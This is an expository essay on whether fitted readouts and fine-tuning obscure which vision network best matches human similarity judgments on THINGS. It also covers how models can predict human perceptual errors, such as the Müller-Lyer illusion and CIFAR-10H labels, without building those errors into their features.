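OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 learned to match photographs with captions, while the vision transformer ViT-L/16 learned to sort photographs into classes. With a full linear readout, CLIP ResNet-50 predicts 59.6% of people's THINGS choices and ViT-L/16 predicts 59.3%. These scores are weak evidence about which network organizes objects more like people do, because the readout can hide large differences between backbones.

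Suppose one backbone has a strong "animal" feature and a weak "green" one, so it represents a lizard as (10, 1), a cat as (10, 0) and a leaf as (0, 1). Another has the strengths reversed and represents them as (1, 10), (1, 0) and (0, 10). The lizard is closer to the cat in the first backbone and to the leaf in the second. A readout that multiplies the second backbone's "animal" feature by 10 and divides its "green" feature by 10 makes its representations identical to the first's, so no test of the resulting predictions can distinguish the two backbones.

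Real backbones don't share their features that completely, so they might still differ enough after a readout for the right model to fit best. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using simulated experiments where they knew which model was right.

### Twenty networks in the place of people

For each of 20 vision networks, all from 2023 or earlier, the team fitted a full linear map to the THINGS choices. Like AligNet's readout, the fit used a penalty that pulls the map towards a scaled identity. The team then used each fitted network in turn to generate synthetic answers.

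Synthetic answers can fairly substitute for human ones only if they vary as much. Avitan and Golan therefore adjusted the softmax temperature of each fitted network until its most probable answer had an average probability of 67.8%, their estimate of the noise ceiling. They then sampled one answer from the network's probabilities for each new triplet, as if one person had judged it.

Next, the team returned all 20 networks, including the source, to their original features and fitted a new linear map for each to the synthetic answers. They then selected the network that best predicted answers about held-out images. If predictive accuracy identifies the underlying representation, that network should be the source.

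Each network was the source 30 times, giving 600 simulated experiments for each amount of data. Picking a winner at random would be right 5% of the time. The source won less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training triplets, and less than half the time with about 100,000. This share, called recovery, levelled off below 80% even with 4.2 million training triplets, nearly as many as there are THINGS responses.

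This measure is strict because it counts a source that loses by a tiny margin as a failure, when a careful researcher might have reported a tie. But the errors followed a pattern. Four networks ranked worse than second on average at predicting answers they had generated, and CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly won when another network was the source. CLIP ResNet-50 also has the highest score of the 20 on the real THINGS choices, so its first place there is weak evidence that people's representation resembles its own.

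A network with more features has a larger map to fit, which might give it an unfair advantage. The team repeated the simulations with 500 principal components per network, so every map had 250,000 entries, and recovery did not improve. Recovery might also have been limited by the number of training images. Each fit used about 990, fewer than most of the networks have features, so even unlimited triplets could not determine the map in every direction. The control counts against this explanation too, because 990 images are enough to cover every direction when there are only 500 components.

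Adding ten networks, most of them trained on images and text and some as recent as 2025, lowered recovery to about 70%. The team also checked how often the winner had the same type of training as the source (class labels, images alone, or images with text). It did in only 73.7% of cases. That figure includes the cases where the winner was the source itself, so most of the false winners must have had a different type of training. The winner's architecture matched the source's in 70.3% of cases, with only convolutional networks and transformers to choose between.

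### Large shifts and many dimensions

To find out when the source loses, Avitan and Golan used a regression to relate its lead in accuracy over a rival to properties of both networks, across 11,400 source-rival pairings. One property was how much the fit to THINGS had changed a network's geometry, which they measured as 1 minus a correlation between the distances before and after the fit. This change was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, an older classifier.

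Sources with a large shift had smaller leads, and rivals with a large shift fell further behind. A likely reason is that a network whose original features are far from human judgments has to learn the whole shift again from noisy answers, while the penalty pulls it back towards those features.

Researchers who fit a readout assume that a model can be right up to a linear map. On that assumption, Inception-ResNet-v2 is the correct answer, and the method often fails to identify it. Some of these false wins would be reasonable if the question were which model's original features most resemble the synthetic participant, because after a large shift the fitted Inception-ResNet-v2 may well be closer to CLIP's original geometry than to its own.

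The other property that went with smaller leads was a high effective dimensionality of the source's features after fitting. This number describes how many directions account for most of the variation:

```
ED = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²
```

Here *λ_i* is the variance along the *i*-th principal component. Four components with equal variance give an effective dimensionality of 4, while two components with variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or 1.2. Fitting lowered the effective dimensionality for 19 of the 20 networks, for instance from 47 to 16 for CLIP ResNet-50. It rose only for EfficientNet-B7, from 138 to 218, one of the networks that often failed to score highest on their own data. Similarities that depend on many directions are presumably harder to relearn from a limited number of images.

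The evidence for an effect of dimensionality is weaker than the evidence for an effect of the shifts. When the team replaced effective dimensionality with an estimate based on distances between nearest neighbours, dimensionality no longer had a significant effect, but the shifts still did. All 11,400 pairings also come from the same 20 networks, so they provide less evidence than 11,400 independent pairings would.

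### More accurate, less identifiable

The obvious remedy is a less flexible readout, but it lowers accuracy. The table summarizes the 20 networks' percentage scores on the real THINGS choices for held-out images.

| Readout | Average | Lowest network | Highest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 36.9 | 53.7 |
| Diagonal (one weight per feature) | 49.4 | 39.9 | 55.8 |
| 30 output dimensions | 55.7 | 51.2 | 59.4 |
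| Full | 55.5 | 50.7 | 59.6 |

Going from no readout to a full one raises the average by 12 points and shrinks the gap between the best and worst network from 17 points to 9. When Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery experiments at different levels of flexibility, they also found that more flexible maps predicted people better but made the source harder to identify.

The paper's text describes a gain in accuracy at every step up to the full map, but for 16 of the 20 networks, the map with 30 output dimensions did slightly better than the full one. On THINGS, then, a researcher can use a much less flexible map without losing accuracy.

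The recovery experiments may make simple readouts look safer than they are. The team always used the same type of map to generate the answers and to evaluate the networks, so in the test without fitting, the synthetic participants also used unfitted features. Real people probably weight features differently from any network. If so, comparing unfitted networks could also pick the wrong one, perhaps one with poorer features whose weights happen to be closer to people's. The simulations also always include the true source among the candidates, whereas in a real experiment no candidate is a human brain. Avitan and Golan therefore treat good recovery as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison.

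### Forecasting people or explaining them

Misidentification matters little for predicting human judgments. Someone who wants to sort a photo collection the way people would can use CLIP ResNet-50 or ViT-L/16 with a readout, and test it on held-out judgments of similar photographs. The choice of model could matter for other kinds of pictures, since two models that agree on THINGS may disagree elsewhere, but testing both on new judgments of those pictures would show whether it does.

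A high score doesn't by itself show that a model sees as people do, or that the brain learns as the model did. If a network trained on labels and one trained on captions can each produce the other's answers after a linear map, a high score doesn't favour either theory of learning. *On cognitive modeling and other minds* raises the same problem in a philosophical discussion of whether plants and bacteria have cognition. It argues that fitting a model of a cognitive process to behaviour is not, on its own, strong evidence that the process is there, let alone that humans share it.

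### Choosing pictures on which the models disagree

Avitan and Golan recommend using stimuli on which the candidate models make different predictions. Most random triplets do little to distinguish the models, because nearly every reasonable model gives the same answer for a triplet such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did this with faces in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. They compared six networks with the same VGG-16 architecture but different training. Two learned to recognize individual people, two to compress and reconstruct face images, one to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a computer-generated face, and one to classify ImageNet objects. An algorithm then adjusted generated faces step by step to widen the margin by which each network would predict the judgments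 better than its closest rival if that network were their true source. The algorithm used one trained copy of each network as the source of the judgments and a separately trained copy to predict them, to avoid rewarding quirks of a single training run.

In total, 864 people ordered pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. The six networks did not differ significantly on random frontal faces from a 3D face model. On the optimized faces, two networks, both trained on synthetic faces, did significantly worse than the other four. Simulated recovery was also higher with optimized faces, but the team had chosen 12 of 36 candidate sets partly for their high recovery, which may exaggerate the advantage.

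Even with better stimuli, no single network was best overall. The network that recovers the causes of an image was among the best on faces from the 3D model, while the one trained to recognize people in real photographs was best on photorealistic faces. Across all conditions, these two and the ImageNet classifier were statistically tied, and all six networks were well below the noise ceiling.

Guo and colleagues chose not to fit the networks to human judgments, because fitting can obscure what the original training contributed. Their study therefore doesn't show whether optimized stimuli would still separate the networks after each had its own fitted readout. Such a readout can remove some of the disagreements that the stimuli exploit. Testing this would require optimizing the stimuli to find images on which the networks still disagree after fitting.

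### Constraining the readout

The second remedy is to allow only readouts that could plausibly describe differences between people or between brains. Avitan and Golan suggest limiting the map to the amount of variation between individuals, since a model that needs more adjustment to match a person than one person needs to match another is probably not organized like a person. They also suggest requiring the transformed features to be non-negative, so that they can't cancel each other, and estimating a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set. They tested the diagonal and thin maps but not these other constraints.

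Their last suggestion is to change the models so that human-like similarities arise from the original training and need little adjustment afterwards. The network trained on eight broad classes is one example.

### Matching objects without their names

Researchers can also compare representations with a harder test, without fitting anything to the network. In representational similarity analysis, they already know which object is which in both sets of distances. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, removed the object labels and tested whether the distances alone were enough to recover which objects matched.

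Suppose people's distances are 1 between cat and dog, 5 between cat and truck, and 6 between dog and truck. If a network has the same three distances between three unnamed objects, there is only one way to match the names to the objects so that all the distances agree. But if the network puts the cat and the dog at equal distances from the truck, swapping their names fits equally well, so we can identify the truck but can only guess which of the others is the cat. A network that gets only the broad categories right would fail in this way.

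The method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the assignment with the smallest total mismatch:

```
minimize over Γ:   Σ_ijkl (D_ij − D'_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl
```

*D_ij* is the human distance between objects *i* and *j*, *D'_kl* is the network's distance between objects *k* and *l*, and *Γ_ik* is how much of human object *i* the method assigns to network object *k*. The search can get stuck on a poor assignment, so the team ran it 500 times from random starting points and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. The human distances came from an embedding fitted to the 4.7 million THINGS judgments without a network.

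The team compared 27 networks, three of them untrained. The table shows a typical correlation for each group, and the last two columns show the results of the group's best networks. "Same object" is the share of the 1,854 objects that the method matched correctly, and chance is about 0.05%. "Same category" uses 20 broad categories, and chance is about 15%.

| Training | Correlation with human distances | Same object | Same category |
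|---|---|---|---|
| Images and captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% | about 50% |
| Class labels | about 0.4 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images alone, then class labels | about 0.45 | about 10% | over 40% |
| Images alone, contrastive | about 0.4 | chance | chance |

The correlations are nearly the same for networks trained on labels and networks trained on images alone, but the matching results differ. The team's main example, a CLIP model, matched 26.2% of the objects, while a ResNet-50 trained contrastively on images alone matched none. However, when the team grouped the image-only networks' features into clusters, the clusters fitted the human categories about as well as the supervised networks' clusters did.

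Linear readouts hide this difference. Avitan and Golan report that a ResNet-50 trained on images alone with SwAV reached 56.2% on THINGS with a full readout, slightly more than the 55.6% of a ResNet-50 trained on labels. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is indirect, but it fits the view that both kinds of network contain the relevant information and arrange it differently.

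A high matching rate is hard to get by accident, but it is difficult to tell what a low one means. Many networks trained on labels or captions also scored near chance when the team kept the assignment with the smallest mismatch. When the team used the right answers to pick the best of the 500 assignments, most of these networks reached about 10%, while the best image-only network reached 1.46%. So at least some of the low scores come from the search rather than the representation. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the differences to language, but acknowledge that they couldn't control for architecture or training images. Class labels may help simply because they group objects into categories.

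### Does the same doubt apply to fine-tuned backbones?

Avitan and Golan tested only linear maps on frozen features. The problem is likely to be at least as bad with fine-tuning, which can change a network far more than a linear map can. AligNet's students reached similar THINGS scores from very different starting points, and even a ViT-B trained from random weights scored nearly as high, so we can learn very little about the original backbone from a high score after fine-tuning.

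A claim about the fine-tuned network is easier to defend because the network's own features produce the similarities, and researchers can test them on new judgments without further fitting. The AligNet team ran this test with its Levels triplets. It also ran an experiment, similar to the tests with optimized faces, using photographs on which two versions of ViT-B disagreed. That experiment is good evidence about two versions of one backbone, but it doesn't show which of several fine-tuned backbones is closest to people.

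Even if similarities match at the output, the representations in earlier layers may still differ. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed deep networks without nonlinearities, where a change in one layer can offset a change in the layer before it. A network that doubles a signal and then halves it computes the same function as one that leaves it alone, but the signal between the two steps is different. They also found that how well one network's hidden features linearly predict another's depends more on the type of solution each network reached than on whether they compute the same function. Their results apply to fine-tuned vision transformers only by analogy.

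Takahashi and colleagues tested two contrastive networks, a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-152, before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. Both went from chance to matching about 10% of the objects. This shows that fine-tuning can bring a network's fine structure closer to people's without any human similarity judgments, but the study did not test backbones fine-tuned on such judgments.

A direct test would repeat the recovery study with fine-tuning in place of the linear map. Researchers would fine-tune several backbones on human judgments, generate synthetic answers from each, and fine-tune fresh copies of all the original backbones on those answers. With five backbones, this takes five initial fine-tuning runs, then 25 more for each repetition. If the backbone that produced the answers rarely fit them best, researchers could not use agreement with people after fine-tuning to decide which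 pretraining is most human-like. The test images would have to be new to every network and should include some on which the fine-tuned networks disagree.

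## Predicting human errors without building them into the features

A model that predicts human judgments well has to predict the mistaken ones too, and predicting the mistakes is sometimes useful in itself. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driverless car that has to infer what nearby human drivers will do. If a driver is about to misjudge a gap, the car should predict the misjudgment, but it also needs an accurate estimate of the gap's width.

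A system can forecast a human mistake without making it, or the reverse. It forecasts the mistake if it correctly predicts what people will wrongly report, and makes the mistake if its own best estimate of the fact is wrong in the same direction as theirs.

### Two lines with fins

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the short fins at their ends. The line whose fins open outward looks longer than the one whose fins fold back.

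In a constructed example, a backbone's two features are a line's length in centimetres and its fin direction (+1 for outward, −1 for folded back). Two lines are both 10 cm long, but people report 11 cm for the one with outward fins and 9 cm for the one with folded-back fins. A linear readout with weights *a* and *b* has to satisfy 10*a* + *b* = 11 and 10*a* − *b* = 9, so both weights are 1. A readout for physical length uses the same features with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

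| Line | Features | Predicted report, weights (1, 1) | Physical length, weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins outward | (10, +1) | 11 | 10 |
| Fins folded back | (10, −1) | 9 | 10 |

The system predicts the illusion exactly from features that contain no error, but only because those features include the fin direction. If a backbone measured length perfectly and ignored the fins, it would give both lines the same features, and no readout could predict which line people will overestimate.

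If the system keeps the predicted report and discards the features, it can no longer distinguish some lines of different lengths. For example, a report of 11 cm could come from a 10 cm line with outward fins or a 12 cm line with folded fins.

Fine-tuning the backbone on the reports might change the features to (11, +1) and (9, −1). The old length readout then gives 11 and 9, but a new readout with weights of 1 and −1 still recovers the real lengths, 10 and 10. Fine-tuning might instead change the features to (11, 0) and (9, 0), because the fin direction no longer helps reduce the loss once the length feature matches people's reports. No readout can then recover the real lengths.

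### What a frozen backbone guarantees

Freezing the backbone leaves its features unchanged, so any information a readout could extract from them before the fit can still be extracted afterwards, however badly the fitted readout distorts its own output.

If the system stores only the transformed features *Wx* + *b*, the guarantee holds only if *W* is invertible. In the example, a *W* with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) turns the first line into (11, 10). The second number is the length, and the first number minus the second is the fin direction. A *W* with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) leaves only the sum of the length and fin direction, 11.

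The second matrix is rank-deficient, so *Wu* = 0 for some direction *u*, and two images whose features differ by *u* have identical outputs. Any readout with fewer outputs than inputs has this property. A readout that maps 768 features to 32 outputs erases at least 736 independent directions, which does no harm as long as the original 768 features are still available.

In the gLocal and AligNet readouts, *W* is more likely to be invertible because it is pulled towards a scaled identity, *mI*. If the squared entries of *W* − *mI* add up to less than *m*², *W* must be invertible. This condition is strict for a 768 by 768 matrix, since the entries may differ from those of *mI* by only about *m*/768 on average, but many matrices that fail it are still invertible.

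Even when *W* is invertible, small errors in its output can cause large errors in the recovered features. If the rows of *W* are (1, 1) and (0, 0.01), the first line becomes (11, 0.01), and the length is 11 − 100 × 0.01 = 10. An error of 0.005 in the second number, perhaps from rounding, shifts the recovered length by half a centimetre.

The original features can still be wrong. A backbone can have human-like errors before anyone fits it to human judgments, and freezing it preserves those errors. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) reviews several such networks, including convolutional ones that reproduce brightness illusions after their filters adapt to natural images.

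*MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on networks, looked for such errors by training readouts on the layers of several networks to estimate size or length, then testing them on illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller to people when large circles surround it, but one network's readout overestimated its size. Two kinds of vision transformer came closer to the human pattern on the Müller-Lyer figure, but only at some layers, and their errors rose steeply at the last one. According to the paper, the readouts may have been too simple or had too little training, so these results don't settle whether the features contain the illusions. The errors at the last layer are still a reason to check that this layer, which most readouts use, represents length well.

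Good features also don't supply the second readout, which has weights (1, 0). Someone has to measure the lines to get those weights, because human reports give (1, 1) and contain no evidence that the fins should have zero weight.

### The objection from saved copies

Fine-tuning can also preserve the original features, through either a saved copy of the old weights or a removable LoRA. The fine-tuned network can then predict human judgments while the original network estimates the physical quantities, so a readout is not the only way to keep the two separate.

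I think this objection is right about what is possible, and it reduces the readout's advantage to one of cost and convenience.

 

Fine-tuning can require much more computation than a readout. A ViT-B usually applies nearly all of its weights to each of 196 patches, which takes around 17 billion multiplications per picture. A 768 by 768 readout adds only about 590,000, whereas fine-tuning generally requires a second pass to produce both the original and the fine-tuned outputs. If the LoRA changes only the last three of twelve layers, however, both versions can share one run of the first nine, so the extra computation falls to about a quarter of a full pass.

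A fine-tuned network can also have two outputs, one trained on people's reports and one on measured lengths. This needs only one pass, but the training data determine how much of the original information the network keeps. For a backbone whose frozen features predict people poorly, such as the supervised ViTs in the AligNet study, better predictions may be worth a second pass.

### When the bias comes back

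Keeping the original features doesn't help if the rest of the system never uses them. Suppose a robot has to pick lines that fit into a 10.5 cm gap, and its planner receives only predictions of the lengths people would report. It rejects a 10 cm line with outward fins because the predicted report is 11 cm, and it accepts an 11 cm line with folded fins because the predicted report is 10 cm. The robot makes the human mistake even though the backbone is as accurate as before.

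The same can happen in an image search that stores only transformed vectors to save space. A classifier trained on those vectors might learn to correct the bias if *W* is invertible and the training set has enough correctly labeled examples. A search by cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so any distortion of the distances by the transform affects its results. A designer therefore has to decide whether each component needs accurate information about the images or a prediction of how people will judge them.

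### Two uses of the same human labels

People's errors are easy to identify in the CIFAR-10H dataset because each image has an official label. The dataset contains 511,400 human classifications of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. About 50 people classified each image. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports that people chose the official label 95% of the time on average, but that the figure for single images ranged from 9% to 100%.

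In the published version of that study, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, left the networks unchanged and fitted psychological models of categorization on top. One of these is the prototype model, which compares an image with the average member of each category:

```
d_i = Σ_k w_k (y_k − μ_ik)²
p(people answer i) = exp(−γ d_i) / Σ_j exp(−γ d_j)
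```

Here *y_k* is the image's value on feature *k*, *μ_ik* is the average value of that feature in category *i*, and *w_k* is the feature's weight. With a higher γ, the model predicts more agreement among people. Suppose a blurry cat has a distance of 1 from the average cat and 2 from the average dog, and every other category is far away. With γ at 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will answer "cat" and 27% will mistakenly answer "dog", while the system as a whole can still label the picture a cat.

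The weights *w_k* make this a readout, much like the one-weight-per-feature map for similarity ratings. A more flexible version has separate weights for each category. With features from DenseNet, a convolutional classifier, the best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer 3% better than the classifier's own output probabilities did. When most people label an image correctly, their second most common answer is the most common error, so this score roughly measures how well a model predicts mistakes. The gains came mainly on ambiguous images, with no apparent loss on clear ones.

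The choice of backbone affected the predictions more than the choice of psychological model. Features from two supervised classifiers predicted people's responses well, while raw pixels, hand-designed features and features from a network trained without labels did badly. The frozen DenseNet's own labels were 93% accurate, slightly below the human average.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues used the same judgments to change whole networks. In one experiment, they fine-tuned eight convolutional networks already trained on CIFAR-10, using 9,000 of the 10,000 images at a time. They trained one version of each network on the official labels and another on the distribution of human answers. The table gives the average negative log-probability for images outside the fine-tuning set, so lower is better. The last column uses 2,000 newer photographs of the same categories.

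| Network | Fine-tuned on | Human answers | Official labels | Official labels, newer photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Official labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| VGG | Human answers | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet | Official labels | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet | Human answers | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| PyramidNet | Official labels | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| PyramidNet | Human answers | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

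Training on human answers made these networks much better at predicting people's answers. It also made them slightly less confident in the official labels of the original images, which is the closest result in the table to a network learning human errors. But Peterson and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, and on the newer photographs the networks gave the official labels more probability than before.

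They also trained networks from random weights. Learning from human answers raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on pictures less similar to the training images, such as ibexes and gazelles under the label "deer". These networks date from 2019 or earlier.

The human answers could improve accuracy because most of the people were right. If 70% of people answer "cat" for a picture of a cat and 30% answer "dog", a network that reproduces these shares exactly still has "cat" as its top answer. It makes the human mistake only when the most popular answer is wrong, as it must be for the image that 9% of people got right.

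The two studies don't show which approach predicts human errors better. Peterson and colleagues report an average improvement of 5% in predicting the second most common answer, compared with 3% for the prototype model. But they trained both their networks and the baselines on 9,000 images, while the prototype model was compared with a DenseNet trained on 50,000.

Networks can make some human-like errors without being trained on human errors. *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks* tested networks that had learned from other categories and then saw a few labelled CIFAR-10 images. The networks confused the categories in a pattern qualitatively similar to people's, whether or not their original training had used labels. Cats and dogs look alike in small pictures, so anything that learns from the pictures is likely to confuse them.

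### Tests with illusions

Illusions are a harder case than CIFAR-10H because most people err in the same direction. A network that imitates the typical answer will therefore be wrong, and collecting more human answers doesn't help. Recent studies have tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, on illusions.

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new images based on 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended thinking. The models gave the illusory answer in 0.4% to 13% of cases when he asked for the physical fact, and in 71% to 89% when he told them that fact and asked how the picture looked. Each model gave both kinds of answer with the same weights, depending on the question.

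Asking which line looks longer, even after stating that the lines are equal, partly leads the model toward the illusion's answer. Watanabe therefore also drew each figure with its fins or other misleading elements reversed. A model with a fixed bias toward "top" would give the illusion's answer half the time. Sonnet with thinking gave it in 85% of the answers that named a side, and in all such answers for the Müller-Lyer figure. Haiku without thinking was close to chance.

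It is less clear that the models measured anything when they gave the physically correct answer. In the illusion images with two things to compare, the correct answer was always that they were the same, so a model could recognize a famous figure and recall that its lines are equal. Watanabe also included lines that differed by 10%, and Sonnet almost always picked the longer one, but those images had no fins. Recognition clearly plays some part, because the models still reported a triangle in the Kanizsa figure, where people normally see a triangle that isn't drawn, at least 90% of the time when the image had been altered so that people should see no illusion.

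Two earlier studies changed the figures so that the familiar answer was wrong. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026), models tended to say that an illusion held even after the researchers had altered the image so that it no longer did. The paper attributes this mainly to training data full of genuine illusions and considers inherited human perception an unlikely cause. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini gave the standard Müller-Lyer answer even when the picture had fins and no lines. A model can therefore give the same answer as people from memory of the figure, without making the perceptual error or measuring anything that could be used to predict it.

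*SMSP* (2026) used fine-tuning to remove errors. A small vision-language model trained on pictures with hidden characters got better at finding such characters, but on pictures with other hidden patterns it did about as well as before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on human errors might be just as narrow, so that the model reproduces the illusion it was trained on but not others.

None of these studies compares a readout with fine-tuning on the same human errors, and Watanabe collected no human data. A fair comparison needs figures in which real length and fin direction vary independently, along with people's length estimates for each figure. Watanabe's published drawing code could produce the figures. Researchers would fit one readout on the frozen features to the estimates and another to the real lengths, then fine-tune a copy of the backbone on the estimates. Refitting the length readout on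 the copy would show whether fine-tuning had only changed how the features encode real length or had left it impossible to read out.

### Human flaws and human structure

Muttenthaler and colleagues, who developed AligNet, write that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable in a technical system. They suggest looking for ways to learn from human knowledge without adopting human imperfections.

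Their own results are also among the best evidence for letting human judgments shape the features, since most AligNet students became better at learning from one example. Peterson and colleagues explain that even human errors can help, because people's confusions tend to follow real resemblances. A network that confuses a dog with a cat has probably learned something more useful than one that confuses a dog with a truck.

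This evidence doesn't cover systematic errors. An odd-one-out triplet has no physically correct answer, so AligNet's students had little chance to learn a false one. In CIFAR-10H, the most common answer was usually correct. With the finned lines, the average report stays at 11 no matter how many people look, and training a backbone to match that average wouldn't help it measure the line.
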